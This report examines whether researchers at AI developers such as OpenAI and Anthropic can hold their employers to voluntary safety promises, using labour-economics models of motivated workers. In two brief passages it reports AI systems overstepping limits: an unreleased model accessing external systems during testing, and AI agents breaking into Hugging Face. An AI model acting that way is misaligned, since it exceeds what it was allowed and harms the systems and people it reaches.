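# Mission-driven researchers as enforcers of AI developers' safety promises

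## What AI developers promise, and why their staff might hold them to it

Companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish statements about how they will keep those models from causing severe harm. Some of these statements describe work already done, and others are safety promises, in which the developer says publicly that it will take, or refrain from, some action for the sake of safety. Outsiders have little power to enforce these promises. The researchers who build and test the models are better placed to do so because they work inside the company, the company needs them, and some of them took the job partly because of what it promised. The company's leaders may keep a promise that no court would enforce if they know that these researchers would resign, work less hard or speak out if it were broken.

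### What the promises look like

Some promises concern resources. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, whose task was to find ways for people to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, the company dedicated to the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", compute being the processing power that trains and runs AI models. The wording tied the amount to what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and it left open when in the four years the compute would arrive and who would count it. (The team never got it, according to half a dozen people who spoke to Fortune (2024).)

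Other promises concern tests before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to measuring what a new model can do in three areas before deploying it: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry, for instance, if it can give people with only basic training meaningfully more help in making known biological or chemical weapons than the tools available in 2021 could. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI itself sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are enough. An internal advisory group recommends which safeguards to accept, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

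The third kind is a promise to stop. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Higher levels required stricter safeguards. The company wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its ability to make them safe. Keeping this promise could set a developer back more than keeping any other, because its rivals need not pause too. Anthropic removed the provision when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

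AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' safety practices, urges companies to explain their plans but keep them distinct from binding commitments. For measures that would be burdensome and useless for one company to take alone, it recommends conditional commitments, in which the developer commits to act if it gets assurance that every other leading developer will do the same. Only promises can be breached, and in this report a breach means either breaking a safety promise or weakening it so that it no longer binds when it matters. Weakening counts because a developer can revise an inconvenient promise before having to keep it.

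### Why a promise may be cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when it takes no money or effort to send, does not bind the sender, and cannot be checked by the receiver. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such messages can carry real information when the interests of sender and receiver are close, but carry less as those interests diverge. After a developer makes a safety promise, its interests can diverge from those of the people it made the promise to. The developer benefits early, through goodwill from governments and recruits attracted by the promise. Keeping the promise becomes harder later, when a model is ready to sell and a competitor has just released a similar one. A company may therefore make a promise sincerely and, two years later, prefer not to keep it.

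A developer can usually rewrite its own promise. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) "a living document". The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from management. OpenAI revised its own safety framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". After the revision, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable precautions, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar.

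Developers can have honest reasons to revise their promises. Anthropic (2026) explained its 2026 rewrite by saying that tests of dangerous capabilities had turned out far more ambiguous than it had expected, and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A promise that nobody could amend would preserve early mistakes along with good intentions. But outsiders struggle to tell whether a developer revised a promise because it had learned something or because the change was convenient. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers saw the rewrite as a breach, and that some now gave developers' safety commitments no weight.

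Vague wording makes the problem worse, since a company can keep a vague promise while doing almost anything. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. The scores measure documents, so a careful company with a thin document would do badly. But readers can only judge whether a company kept its word by checking its actions against the document, and Stelling and colleagues found the commitments often too vague for that.

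Even a precise promise can be enforced only if someone can see whether the developer kept it, and outsiders may struggle to tell a thorough test from a hurried one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) described "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and listed safety practices and pre-release testing among the subjects on which the public lacks information.

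Governments have mostly just asked AI developers for promises. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) set out voluntary commitments that the companies intended to keep until regulation covered the same issues. These included having internal and external teams test models by trying to make them misbehave. Three years later, six companies signed a new set of commitments at the White House, on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In December 2026, the administration gave the signatories until the end of the month to hire outside auditors, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A deadline makes a missed promise easier to spot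 but adds no penalty.

State law goes further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The California and New York laws do not require a developer to promise a pause or a share of its compute, and they let a developer loosen its framework if it publishes the change.

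Developers also make some of their promises in documents separate from those they write for regulators, and the most demanding promises are the most likely to fall outside the law. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice, and it described its separate Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for the same purpose and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. It is uncertain how far a regulator could fine either company for departing from its voluntary document, and Stelling and colleagues observe that the meaning of a "violation" under SB 53 remains legally unclear.

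A developer's safety promise is credible if the developer would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Keeping it may mean a late release, lost sales, or using chips for safety research instead of training the next model. Breaking it may lead to fines, lost customers, bad press and trouble with staff. These losses change over time. A developer gives up little by delaying a release when it leads by a year, but a great deal when a rival is a month behind, so a promise can stop being credible even if its wording stays the same.

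Developers do sometimes accept delays for the sake of safety. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards. Its 2025 framework had called for halting further development at the Critical threshold until the company had specified adequate safeguards. But the pause came after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal testing, which gave the company reasons to stop regardless of its promise. The pause therefore does not show which penalty for breaking the promise, if any, led the company to keep it.

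### The staff and their scarcity

Two groups of researchers matter most here. Safety researchers study how models fail, how people might misuse them and how to control them. Capability researchers mainly work on making models more powerful. The groups are defined by people's jobs, which are a poor guide to their motives. Mission-motivated researchers, who value the developer's stated safety aims apart from the pay, may belong to either group.

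Capability researchers are scarce because few companies can afford to train a model at the frontier. People learn much of the craft, such as noticing that a very large training run is going wrong and knowing how to rescue it, by doing it, which they can do at only a few employers. Safety researchers are scarce because their field is young. When OpenAI recruited for Superalignment in 2023, it invited successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch to it, which suggests that few trained candidates were available.

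This scarcity may not last. Anthropic's 2026 policy includes a threshold for models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost. A developer with such a model would have much less to fear from resignations.

For now, some of the promises' credibility also comes from staff. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees explaining, on more than a dozen occasions, that the earlier policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had his crew tie him before they sailed past the Sirens. If this one person's recollection of private conversations is accurate, employees had staked some of their own reputations on the company's word, and a breach would embarrass them as well as their employer.

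### Exit and voice

The usual vocabulary for what discontented staff can do comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman asked how people respond when an organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or they can object in order to change it, which is voice. A customer exits by switching brands and an employee by resigning. Voice runs from a quiet word with a manager to an open letter. (Staff can also stay and put in less effort, a response that fits neither term neatly.)

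Hirschman came to the subject by asking why Nigeria's railways kept performing badly even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries and stopped complaining to the railway, whose managers could count on public money to cover the lost revenue. Exit puts pressure on an organisation only if the loss hurts it, and it can remove the people who would have complained most. Both problems apply to an AI developer. If it can replace the researchers who resign, their departure does it little harm, and those who remain may be the ones who objected least.

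Managers can, however, ignore voice. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hirschman argues that objections carry more force when managers believe the objectors might otherwise leave. Exit and voice can thus strengthen each other, as long as the threat to leave is real and the people making it are still there.

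*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* uses "loyalty" for the attachment that keeps people from leaving an organization and gives their objections time to work. Hirschman argues that this attachment is especially strong when leaving would not free people from the consequences of what the organization does. A researcher who resigns from an AI developer still has to live in a world with its models, and may conclude that the worse the company behaves, the more it needs a conscientious person inside. Hirschman saw this reasoning among American officials who disliked the Vietnam War but hardly ever resigned over it.

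### Pay in shares

Leaving also costs these researchers money, much of it in equity, or ownership in the company. AI developers commonly pay a salary and add a grant of shares or of options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price set at the time of the grant. The grant vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages. In American technology companies this often takes four years, with nothing vesting in the first twelve months and regular instalments after that.

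A researcher who joins with a $4 million grant on such a schedule and resigns after eighteen months keeps $1.5 million and gives up $2.5 million. The loss grows with the company's value, so if that value has doubled by then, the researcher gives up $5 million. New grants each year can mean that the researcher always has unvested equity to lose.

Staff cannot sell shares in a private company on a stock exchange, so they often wait for a tender offer, in which investors or the company itself buy shares from employees at a stated price. The company generally decides when employees can sell, who can take part and how much each person can sell. A stock-market listing loosens that control, usually after a period in which insiders cannot sell. Anthropic had issued a prospectus for a listing by late September 2026. Until they can sell, researchers may be rich on paper but still depend on their employer's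 goodwill to pay for a house. Once they have sold, they may have enough savings to resign without worrying about their next job.

A developer deciding whether to keep an inconvenient promise therefore has staff who would be hard to replace, who may care about the promise, and whose wealth the developer partly controls. Does the fear of losing or alienating them give the developer more reason to keep the promise than to break it?

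## The economics of workers who care about their employer's mission

A developer has reason to fear its researchers' reaction to a broken safety promise only if that reaction would harm it. The most obvious harm is resignations. But researchers who believe in their employer's aims may also accept lower pay and work harder, and they can stop doing both without leaving. Labour economists have studied these effects for decades, mostly in jobs outside AI, such as teaching and medicine.

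### The price of a job feature

A compensating differential is the difference in pay that offsets a job's other good or bad features. The idea goes back to Adam Smith, who observed that public hangmen earned more because their work was so unpleasant. The modern theory comes from Sherwin Rosen. *The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets* (Rosen, 1996) presents it as a way of assigning workers to jobs, so it explains who works where as well as what they earn.

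*Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams 2015), a set of MIT lecture notes, presents the simplest version of Rosen's model. Jobs are either clean or dirty, and workers are equally productive but differ in how much extra pay they would need to accept a dirty job. All dirty jobs pay the same premium, so a worker takes one if the premium is larger than the amount he or she needs. Some employers would lose more output per worker than others by cleaning up, and an employer leaves its workplace dirty if that loss would exceed the premium. The premium adjusts until the number of people willing to take dirty jobs equals the number on offer. As a result, the workers who mind dirt least work for the employers that would lose the most output per worker by removing it.

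The same reasoning works for a safety promise. Suppose ten equally able researchers would give up different amounts of yearly pay to work for a developer that keeps its promises: nothing for the first, $10,000 for the second, and so on up to $90,000 for the tenth. If the developer has four posts, it can fill them with the people who would give up $60,000 or more, and pay them between $50,000 and $60,000 less than other employers. If it paid less than that, it would lose the researcher willing to give up only $60,000. If it paid more, the one willing to give up $50,000 would also apply. The marginal worker, the one closest to being indifferent between the two jobs, determines this pay gap for everyone. If the gap is $55,000, the most committed researcher gives up $35,000 less than the $90,000 she would have accepted, and economists call that difference a rent.

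If the developer grows to eight posts, it has to attract someone who would give up only $20,000, and the pay gap for all eight shrinks to less than that. A large developer can therefore have a small pay gap even if many of its staff care a great deal, because the gap reflects only how much the least committed person it needs to hire cares.

Rents also affect who leaves first. Suppose the four-person developer weakens its promise and each researcher values it a quarter less. The one who would have given up $60,000 for it now values it at $45,000, less than the $55,000 it costs to stay, and leaves. The most committed one still values it at $67,500 and stays. If the promise becomes worthless, all four would be $55,000 a year better off elsewhere, and the developer would have to spend another $220,000 a year to keep them, which is a weak deterrent if the breach is worth millions.

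Rosen's theory assumes that workers know what they are getting. A researcher who accepts lower pay because of a developer's promise gives up money now for something the developer may not have to deliver for years, and can't get that money back if the developer breaks the promise.

The evidence for compensating differentials is also mixed. Williams describes a 1977 study in which Lucas compared American wages with official descriptions of thousands of occupations. Repetitive jobs paid more, as the theory predicts, but jobs that required physical strength generally paid less. Brown reviewed the research in 1980 and found "an uncomfortable number of exceptions". The usual explanation is that able people use some of their earning power to get better working conditions, so good conditions and high pay often appear together in the data.

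Difficulty finding jobs can also hide compensating differentials. Lang and Majumdar (2003), in *The Pricing of Job Characteristics When Markets Do Not Clear*, showed that when workers have to search for openings, wages need not show any such differentials. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) found that workers agree on which firms pay the most but disagree on which firms they would prefer to work for. They attributed half of the wage variation for the same worker to features of jobs other than pay. We therefore need direct evidence, beyond high salaries at a safety-minded developer, to tell whether its researchers are giving up pay to work there.

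### A model of motivated workers

Rosen assumed that workers do the same work whatever they think of their employer. Besley and Ghatak dropped that assumption in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). They were mainly interested in schools, charities and public bureaucracies, whose staff often care about results for their own sake, but they noted that their idea could also apply to profit-making firms with a social cause, such as the cosmetics company The Body Shop.

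Their model has one employer, one worker and one project. The worker chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which is also the project's probability of success. Effort costs the worker e²/2, so each additional bit is harder than the last. Success is worth π to the employer and θ to the worker, and failure is worth nothing to either. The worker's mission motivation, θ, is highest if the employer pursues the mission the worker cares about, lower if it pursues a different one, and zero if either of them cares only about money.

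The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus b if the project succeeds. At an AI developer, b can stand for any reward that depends on success, including a rise in the value of an employee's shares. The worker has no wealth, so the employer can't impose a fine for failure. Pay can't fall below some floor, which is zero in what follows. The employer sets the fixed wage at this floor because only the bonus encourages effort.

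The worker's expected payoff is e(b + θ) − e²/2. A little more effort brings an expected gain of b + θ per unit and costs e per unit, so the worker stops where the two are equal:

e = b + θ

A unit of mission motivation thus produces exactly as much effort as a unit of bonus. The employer's expected profit is the part of π that it keeps, multiplied by the chance of success, or (π − b)(b + θ). Raising b makes success more likely, and each success leaves the employer with π − b. But it also means paying more whenever the project succeeds, which happens with probability b + θ. Profit is highest where these two effects balance, at π − b = b + θ, so:

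b = (π − θ)/2

Substituting this into the earlier expressions gives an effort of (π + θ)/2 and a profit of ((π + θ)/2)². The worker's payoff is half the profit. The employer gains from a higher θ because a more motivated worker tries harder and needs a smaller bonus.

The bonus formula fails if θ is larger than π, because it gives a negative bonus, which the pay floor rules out. The employer then pays no bonus, the worker's effort is θ, and profit is πθ. The formulas also fail if the worker can get a payoff u elsewhere that is higher than the one they give. The employer has to match u, which requires a bonus of √(2u) − θ and results in an effort of √(2u). Motivation then no longer affects effort and only lets the employer pay less. *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents* (Ghatak, 2026) compares this to a tax on what the worker gets out of the mission.

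Suppose π = 0.8 and θ = 0.4. The bonus is 0.2, effort is 0.6, profit is 0.36 and the worker's payoff is 0.18. (Besley and Ghatak assume that π + θ is less than 1, which keeps effort below 1 in every case they consider. These numbers add up to 1.2, but no effort level in the examples below goes above 0.8, so the formulas still work.)

One consequence is that, among organisations whose workers have equally good outside options, those with the best-matched staff pay the smallest bonuses and get the most effort. Besley and Ghatak (2026) return to this point in *Moral Sentiments in Market Economies*, noting that motivated workers often earn less than others but are at least as productive.

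### Sorting, and changing the mission

In the model, workers end up with employers who share their mission. Suppose a researcher who cares about safety works for a company devoted to making AI free for everyone, and a researcher who cares about free access works for a company devoted to safety. If each researcher has a θ of only 0.1, each employer earns about 0.20 and each researcher gets about 0.10. If the employers swapped researchers, each employer could earn 0.36 and each researcher could get 0.18. Besley and Ghatak prove that only matched arrangements are stable, meaning that no employer and worker could both do better by pairing with each other instead.

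The proof assumes that everyone can see what everyone else cares about. But in a job interview, both the candidate and the developer can exaggerate their interest in safety. Ghatak lists workers' hidden motivation and the credibility of an employer's commitment to its mission as open questions in this field.

There is also some experimental evidence against the importance of matching workers to missions. *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* reports that a socially useful mission let employers spend less on incentive pay. But participants worked no harder when the experimenter matched them to a mission than when they got one at random, even in a second experiment with participants selected for their motivation. If AI researchers are similar, a developer that breaks a safety promise could keep much of their motivation by offering another worthy aim, such as curing diseases.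 They may well differ, though, since some of them chose their employer because of its promise, a choice the participants didn't have.

Besley and Ghatak also consider what happens when the employer can choose its mission. They represent the mission as a point on a line from 0 to 1 and assume that each party loses half the square of its distance from its favourite point. Suppose the employer's favourite is 0 and the worker's is 1. If they can write the mission into a contract, the employer will choose the halfway point. Compared with 0, that point is worth 1/8 less to the employer but 3/8 more to the worker, and the employer chooses it because its profit depends on the sum of π and θ. If they can't put the mission in a contract, the employer hires the worker and then picks 0.

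A safety promise falls between these cases, because the developer announces a mission while recruiting but can usually rewrite it. Besley and Ghatak call a move away from the announced mission "mission drift". If workers expect drift, the employer will struggle to recruit motivated people, and if they don't, its existing staff will lose motivation when it happens. Besley and Ghatak suggest that this is one reason for organisations to become nonprofits or appoint trustees to protect the mission.

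The model also implies that motivated workers make an organisation conservative. An employer whose workers care only about money will adopt any change that raises π. With motivated workers, and as long as the basic bonus formula applies, a change is profitable only if it raises π + θ. Besley and Ghatak used this to explain why public bureaucracies resist reforms that look good financially, but the same condition applies to breaking a safety promise. If a breach would reduce θ from 0.4 to 0, it is profitable only if the value of success to the developer, π, rises from 0.8 to more than 1.2, an increase of over 50%.

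This protection lasts only as long as the developer depends on the same workers. Besley and Ghatak point out that an organisation can recover from a change of mission by "rematching", gradually replacing its staff with people who like the new mission. They quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who described recruiting professionals with congenial values as a strategy for changing an organisation. A breach may therefore do the developer a lot of harm at first, but less as it replaces its staff.

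The job market matters too. Besley and Ghatak argue that Margaret Thatcher's attempts to change the mission of Britain's public services in the 1980s reduced motivation there, but had little effect on how staff were paid because unemployment was high. The public sector started to copy private-sector incentives only when jobs became plentiful in the 1990s. This is their interpretation of the history rather than a test of the model, but it fits the idea that employers can get away with disappointing workers who have nowhere else to go.

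### What a breach costs the employer

Go back to the worker with a θ of 0.4, and suppose that a breach reduces it to 0. The employer's best response is to double the bonus from 0.2 to 0.4. Even so, effort falls from 0.6 to 0.4, profit falls from 0.36 to 0.16, and the worker's payoff falls from 0.18 to 0.08. The employer has lost more than half of its profit even though nobody has resigned. (If it had left the bonus alone, effort would have fallen to 0.2 and profit to 0.12.)

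Now suppose the worker, like any replacement, could get a payoff of 0.10 elsewhere. Before the breach this made no difference, because the job was worth 0.18. After the breach the job is worth only 0.08, so the worker will leave unless the employer does something. The table compares what the employer earns from the post in each period, depending on what happens next.

| After the breach | Employer's profit | Loss compared with 0.36 |
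|---|---|---|
| The post stays empty | 0 | 0.36 |
| The worker stays for higher pay | 0.158 | 0.202 |
| The replacement wants only money | 0.158 | 0.202 |
| The replacement shares the new mission | 0.36 | 0 |

Once the motivation has gone, keeping the worker costs the employer little. The bonus has to rise from 0.40 to about 0.45, but the larger bonus also makes the worker try harder, so profit falls only from 0.16 to 0.158. Nearly all of the damage to profit comes from the lost motivation rather than the threat to leave.

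Besley and Ghatak assume that all workers are equally able, so a replacement who wants only money is as profitable as the disillusioned worker. This assumption fits frontier AI research poorly, because a newcomer may need months to learn what the previous person knew. If the post stays empty for one period out of four, the average loss rises to about 0.24. The employer does best when the replacement shares its new mission, and staff are then least likely to enforce the promise. A developer that drops its safety mission and becomes known for moving fast may attract many such replacements.

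A rival developer makes the threat stronger, particularly if it has the mission that the first developer has abandoned. The worker's payoff would be 0.18 at a rival with that mission, compared with 0.08 from staying or from moving to an otherwise identical employer that offers only money. To keep the worker, the first developer would need to offer a bonus of 0.6, which would reduce its profit by 0.24, to 0.12. It could avoid some of this loss by hiring someone who cares only about money and so wouldn't be drawn to the rival's mission. The rival therefore matters most when skilled replacements are hard to find.

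Besley and Ghatak also work out what happens when ordinary profit-seeking employers compete for scarce workers until their profits fall to zero. With the same numbers, every worker has an outside option of 0.32. Before the breach, the developer with the safety mission can attract its worker with a bonus of 0.4, half of what other employers pay, and earns a profit of 0.32. After the breach, it has to pay 0.8 and earns nothing. A replacement who wants only money would also cost 0.8, so in a job market this tight, the developer's entire profit from the post depends on the worker's belief in the mission.

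Competition can also raise the pay of motivated workers before any breach. *Sorting with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2006) studied weak schools that use bonuses to attract good teachers from strong ones. The strong schools have to match the bonuses if their teachers don't much mind where they teach, but may not have to if the teachers strongly prefer strong schools. By the same logic, a developer can underpay its researchers only as long as they think its mission is better than what its rivals offer.

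### When the threat is strong enough

A real developer has many researchers, and a breach may go unnoticed. A simple inequality can take account of both. It is an illustration that builds on the model above, and does not come from Besley and Ghatak. Staff reactions deter a breach if

G < q · n · L · T

where G is what the breach is worth to the developer, q is the chance that staff learn of it, n is the number who react, L is the developer's average loss per person per period, and T is the number of periods that the loss lasts. The right-hand side is the developer's expected loss from staff reactions. Fines and lost customers would come on top of it, so a promise can be credible even if staff reactions alone aren't enough.

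Suppose there is a 50% chance that staff find out about a breach, 30 of them react, and the developer loses 0.2 per person in each of four periods (the loss when motivation disappears but everyone stays). Then the bound is 0.5 × 30 × 0.2 × 4 = 12, so the developer would forgo a breach worth 11 but go ahead with one worth 13. If it could recover in two periods, the bound would fall to 6. If ten of the thirty resigned and their posts stayed empty, the loss per period would rise from 6 to 7.6 and the bound from 12 to 15.2.

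The bound of 12 is slightly more than the 10.8 in profit that the thirty researchers together bring in each period before the breach. But a breach can raise profits across the whole company. If the developer has 1,000 posts that each earn 0.36, it makes 360 per period. A breach that increased this by 3.5% for a single period would be worth 12.6, so the developer would go ahead. Thirty researchers can stop a large company from doing something profitable only if each of them is worth far more to it than an average employee. This may be true of people who know how to rescue a failing training run, but it is less likely to be true of a safety researcher whose work has no effect on the next release.

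The four factors also affect one another. A developer that openly rewrites its policy raises q to 1, because all its staff can read the new version. But it can also explain the change, and if that persuades half of those who would have objected, n falls by half. The expected loss is then the same as if the developer had said nothing and faced a 50% chance of discovery.

T is the hardest to estimate. Rematching could make it short, but later work by Besley and Ghatak suggests the damage might last much longer. *The Evolution of Motivation* (2017) models organisations in which existing staff pass their attitudes on to newcomers, so motivation can build up or fade over time. Ghatak describes a 2025 model, written with Besley and Xu, in which all new workers start out caring only about money and some come to care about the mission through their colleagues. If enough staff are motivated at the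 start, the firm earns the most by keeping its mission permanently. Below a threshold, it earns the most by giving the mission up, and eventually nobody in the firm is motivated. A breach that drives out enough committed people could push a developer below that threshold, and the old culture would not come back by itself.

A developer that foresees this has a stronger reason to keep its promise, but only if it cares about the distant future. The benefits of a motivated workforce build up slowly, and in Ghatak's account an impatient firm may abandon its mission before it sees them. Cabrales and Hauk get a similar result from a different model, in which firms invest in a sense of purpose only as far as it raises profits, and patient firms invest more. Impatience also lowers the bound in the inequality. If the developer gives each period half the weight of the one before, four periods count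 as less than two, and the bound falls from 12 to about 5.6. A developer that believes the next release will decide whether it survives may discount the future even more steeply.

Leaving makes sense for a researcher only if the new job, including its mission, is better by more than the pay and shares they would give up. In the example, a disillusioned worker gets 0.08 per period by staying and 0.10 by leaving, so leaving is worth 0.08 more over four periods. These payoffs already include pay, so unvested shares worth more than 0.08 would keep the worker. That is less than the 0.12 the worker expected to earn in bonuses in a single period before the breach. If a matching rival offered 0.18, the shares would have to be worth more than 0.40. But a worker who stays only for the shares has still lost their motivation, so the developer loses about 0.2 per period.

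The 2005 model may also make leaving look more attractive than it is. It assumes that workers get nothing from the mission of an employer they don't work for, so a worker who leaves stops caring what the old employer does. Ghatak notes that Besley and Ghatak's earlier work on public goods does not make this assumption, and someone who leaves a project still cares how it turns out. A researcher who worries about dangerous AI is likely to keep caring too, and may therefore stay with the developer out of what Hirschman called loyalty.

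### Firms with both profit and purpose

So far the employer has cared only about money, and any change that lowered θ has counted against it. But some companies really pursue both profit and a mission, and sometimes they should put profit first. Besley and Ghatak's *Profit with purpose?* (2017) develops a theory of such firms, called social enterprises. Ghatak's lecture uses a simple model to explain the main difficulty, the "mission integrity problem".

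Suppose a manager must choose between a commercial action and a social one. The commercial action always earns 10 and has no social benefit. The social action earns only 6 but also produces a social benefit, which is 8 in some situations and 2 in others. The social action is therefore better overall in the first kind of situation (14 against 10) and worse in the second (8 against 10). Everyone can see which action the manager chooses, but only the manager knows which situation the firm is in. A manager who cares only about profit will always choose the commercial action, a zealot will always choose the social one, and both will claim that the situation called for their choice.

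A developer is in much the same position as this manager when it revises a safety promise because of ambiguous test results, as Anthropic said it did.

One solution is to remove the manager's choice. Nonprofits require the social action and ordinary companies require the commercial one, but each rule is wrong some of the time. Besley and Ghatak instead propose choosing managers who care about the mission to the right degree. With the numbers above, a manager who gives the social benefit between half and twice as much weight as profit will make the right choice in both situations. If an AI developer had such managers, its staff would have much less need to enforce its promises.

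Ghatak's lecture also covers companies that make ethical promises to their customers, such as not using child labour. Once the customers have paid, the company is tempted to break its word. Ghatak names reputation, independent auditors and managers who believe in the mission as possible remedies. Researchers who joined a developer because of its promises are in a similar position to these customers, except that the company continues to need their work.

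Researchers may also know whether the developer is revising a promise honestly or making a convenient excuse. If they ran the tests, they can tell whether the results were really ambiguous, and they can accept an honest revision but object to an excuse. This would make staff better enforcers than a law that penalised every change, but it depends on whom the developer hires. In their survey *Prosocial motivation and incentives*, Besley and Ghatak (2018) emphasise that selecting the right people matters more when people differ in how much they care. A developer that wants to stay free to change its promises can hire fewer people who would object.

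### What the model leaves out

Developers can break promises gradually. Suppose θ falls from 0.4 to 0 in four equal steps and the worker's outside option is 0.10. The worker's payoff starts at 0.18 and falls to about 0.151, 0.125, 0.101 and then 0.08, so the worker has no reason to leave until the last step. The employer still loses 0.20 of profit in total, provided the worker notices each step and responds to it. But small changes are easier to miss than large ones, and people may get used to them. The model leaves out both possibilities because it assumes workers always know exactly what their employer's mission is worth to them.

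The model also leaves out disagreement about what safety requires. Two researchers can care equally about preventing a catastrophe and still disagree about whether a delayed test matters. Some may even think the promise was a mistake and be glad it was dropped. Suppose that thirty researchers lose their motivation after a change, while ten others approve of it and their θ rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The developer gains 0.11 per period from each of the ten, and the bound falls from 12 to 9.8. The developer will therefore be deterred from a change that outsiders call a breach only to the extent that its own staff also see it as a breach.

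Finally, Besley and Ghatak's model has only one worker per employer, and the inequality adds up individual reactions. Researchers work in teams, and losing five people from a team of six may do much more than five times the damage of losing one. Their decisions also depend on one another. A researcher who resigns alone gives up unvested shares and probably changes nothing, while thirty who resign together might force the developer to back down. If each of the thirty will resign only if the others do, n could be thirty or zero, depending on whether they can find out what their colleagues intend.

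## The view that researchers can keep developers honest

Several people who run AI developers, study them or used to work for them think that researchers already hold some of this power. In terms of the enforcement condition, their view implies that q · n · L · T is often larger than G, where q is the chance that staff learn of a breach, n is the number who react, L is the loss per person, T is how long the loss lasts and G is the developer's gain.

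### Scarce researchers with somewhere to go

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in a 2019 interview, "The best thing AI researchers can do is vote with their feet." He reasoned that researchers were scarce and companies needed to attract them, so each researcher had a lot of influence. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) opens with this remark, which is striking because it comes from an employer.

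Scarcity by itself only raises researchers' pay. It helps safety if some of them choose their employer on safety grounds, and Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, saw a sign of this in Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic. Leike had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team. He resigned in May 2024, publicly complaining about the company's priorities, and joined Anthropic the same month in a role that sounded almost identical. Because the work was so similar, Lazzaro suggested that a developer's safety record might be starting to matter in a market where experienced people reportedly commanded packages of up to $10 million. Lazzaro also expected some engineers to avoid reckless companies for fear of being blamed if a model did serious harm, which would give even researchers with no sense of mission a reason to care about a developer's promises.

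Leike could move to Anthropic because its founders had left OpenAI earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that they left because they felt OpenAI's leaders were not serious enough about building the technology in the right way. Their new company had the mission that disappointed researchers wanted. In Besley and Ghatak's model, such a rival strengthens researchers' threat to leave and can raise both n and L. It is harder to say how much OpenAI lost when Leike left, because the company disbanded his team once both of the team's leaders had gone.

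Senior people do move between AI companies. *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's recruits that year included co-founders of OpenAI and xAI and the president of Microsoft's AI platform. But Anthropic was also worth nearly $1 trillion and preparing to list its shares, so these hires don't show how much the mission mattered to recruits and how much the money did. Refused offers are better evidence of the mission's pull, and Amodei has claimed that plenty of Anthropic's staff turned down Meta's offers in 2025, when Fortune reported signing bonuses of $100 million.

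### What recruits tell the companies they turn down

Amodei thinks that recruits can also change companies they never join. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited chose it because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to "tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that Amodei gave a more laborious version of this advice at a conference in 2024. He suggested that recruits write the rival a document listing their reasons. He said that "after that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it" and before long has a team doing the same thing as Anthropic.

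Amodei claims that this works "almost without fail", and that other companies become much more interested in X once a few candidates have named it. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it needs no organiser, and thinks people underestimate it for that reason. It is part of what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which developers copy one another's good practices to compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the aim as "to make safety something on which AI companies compete".

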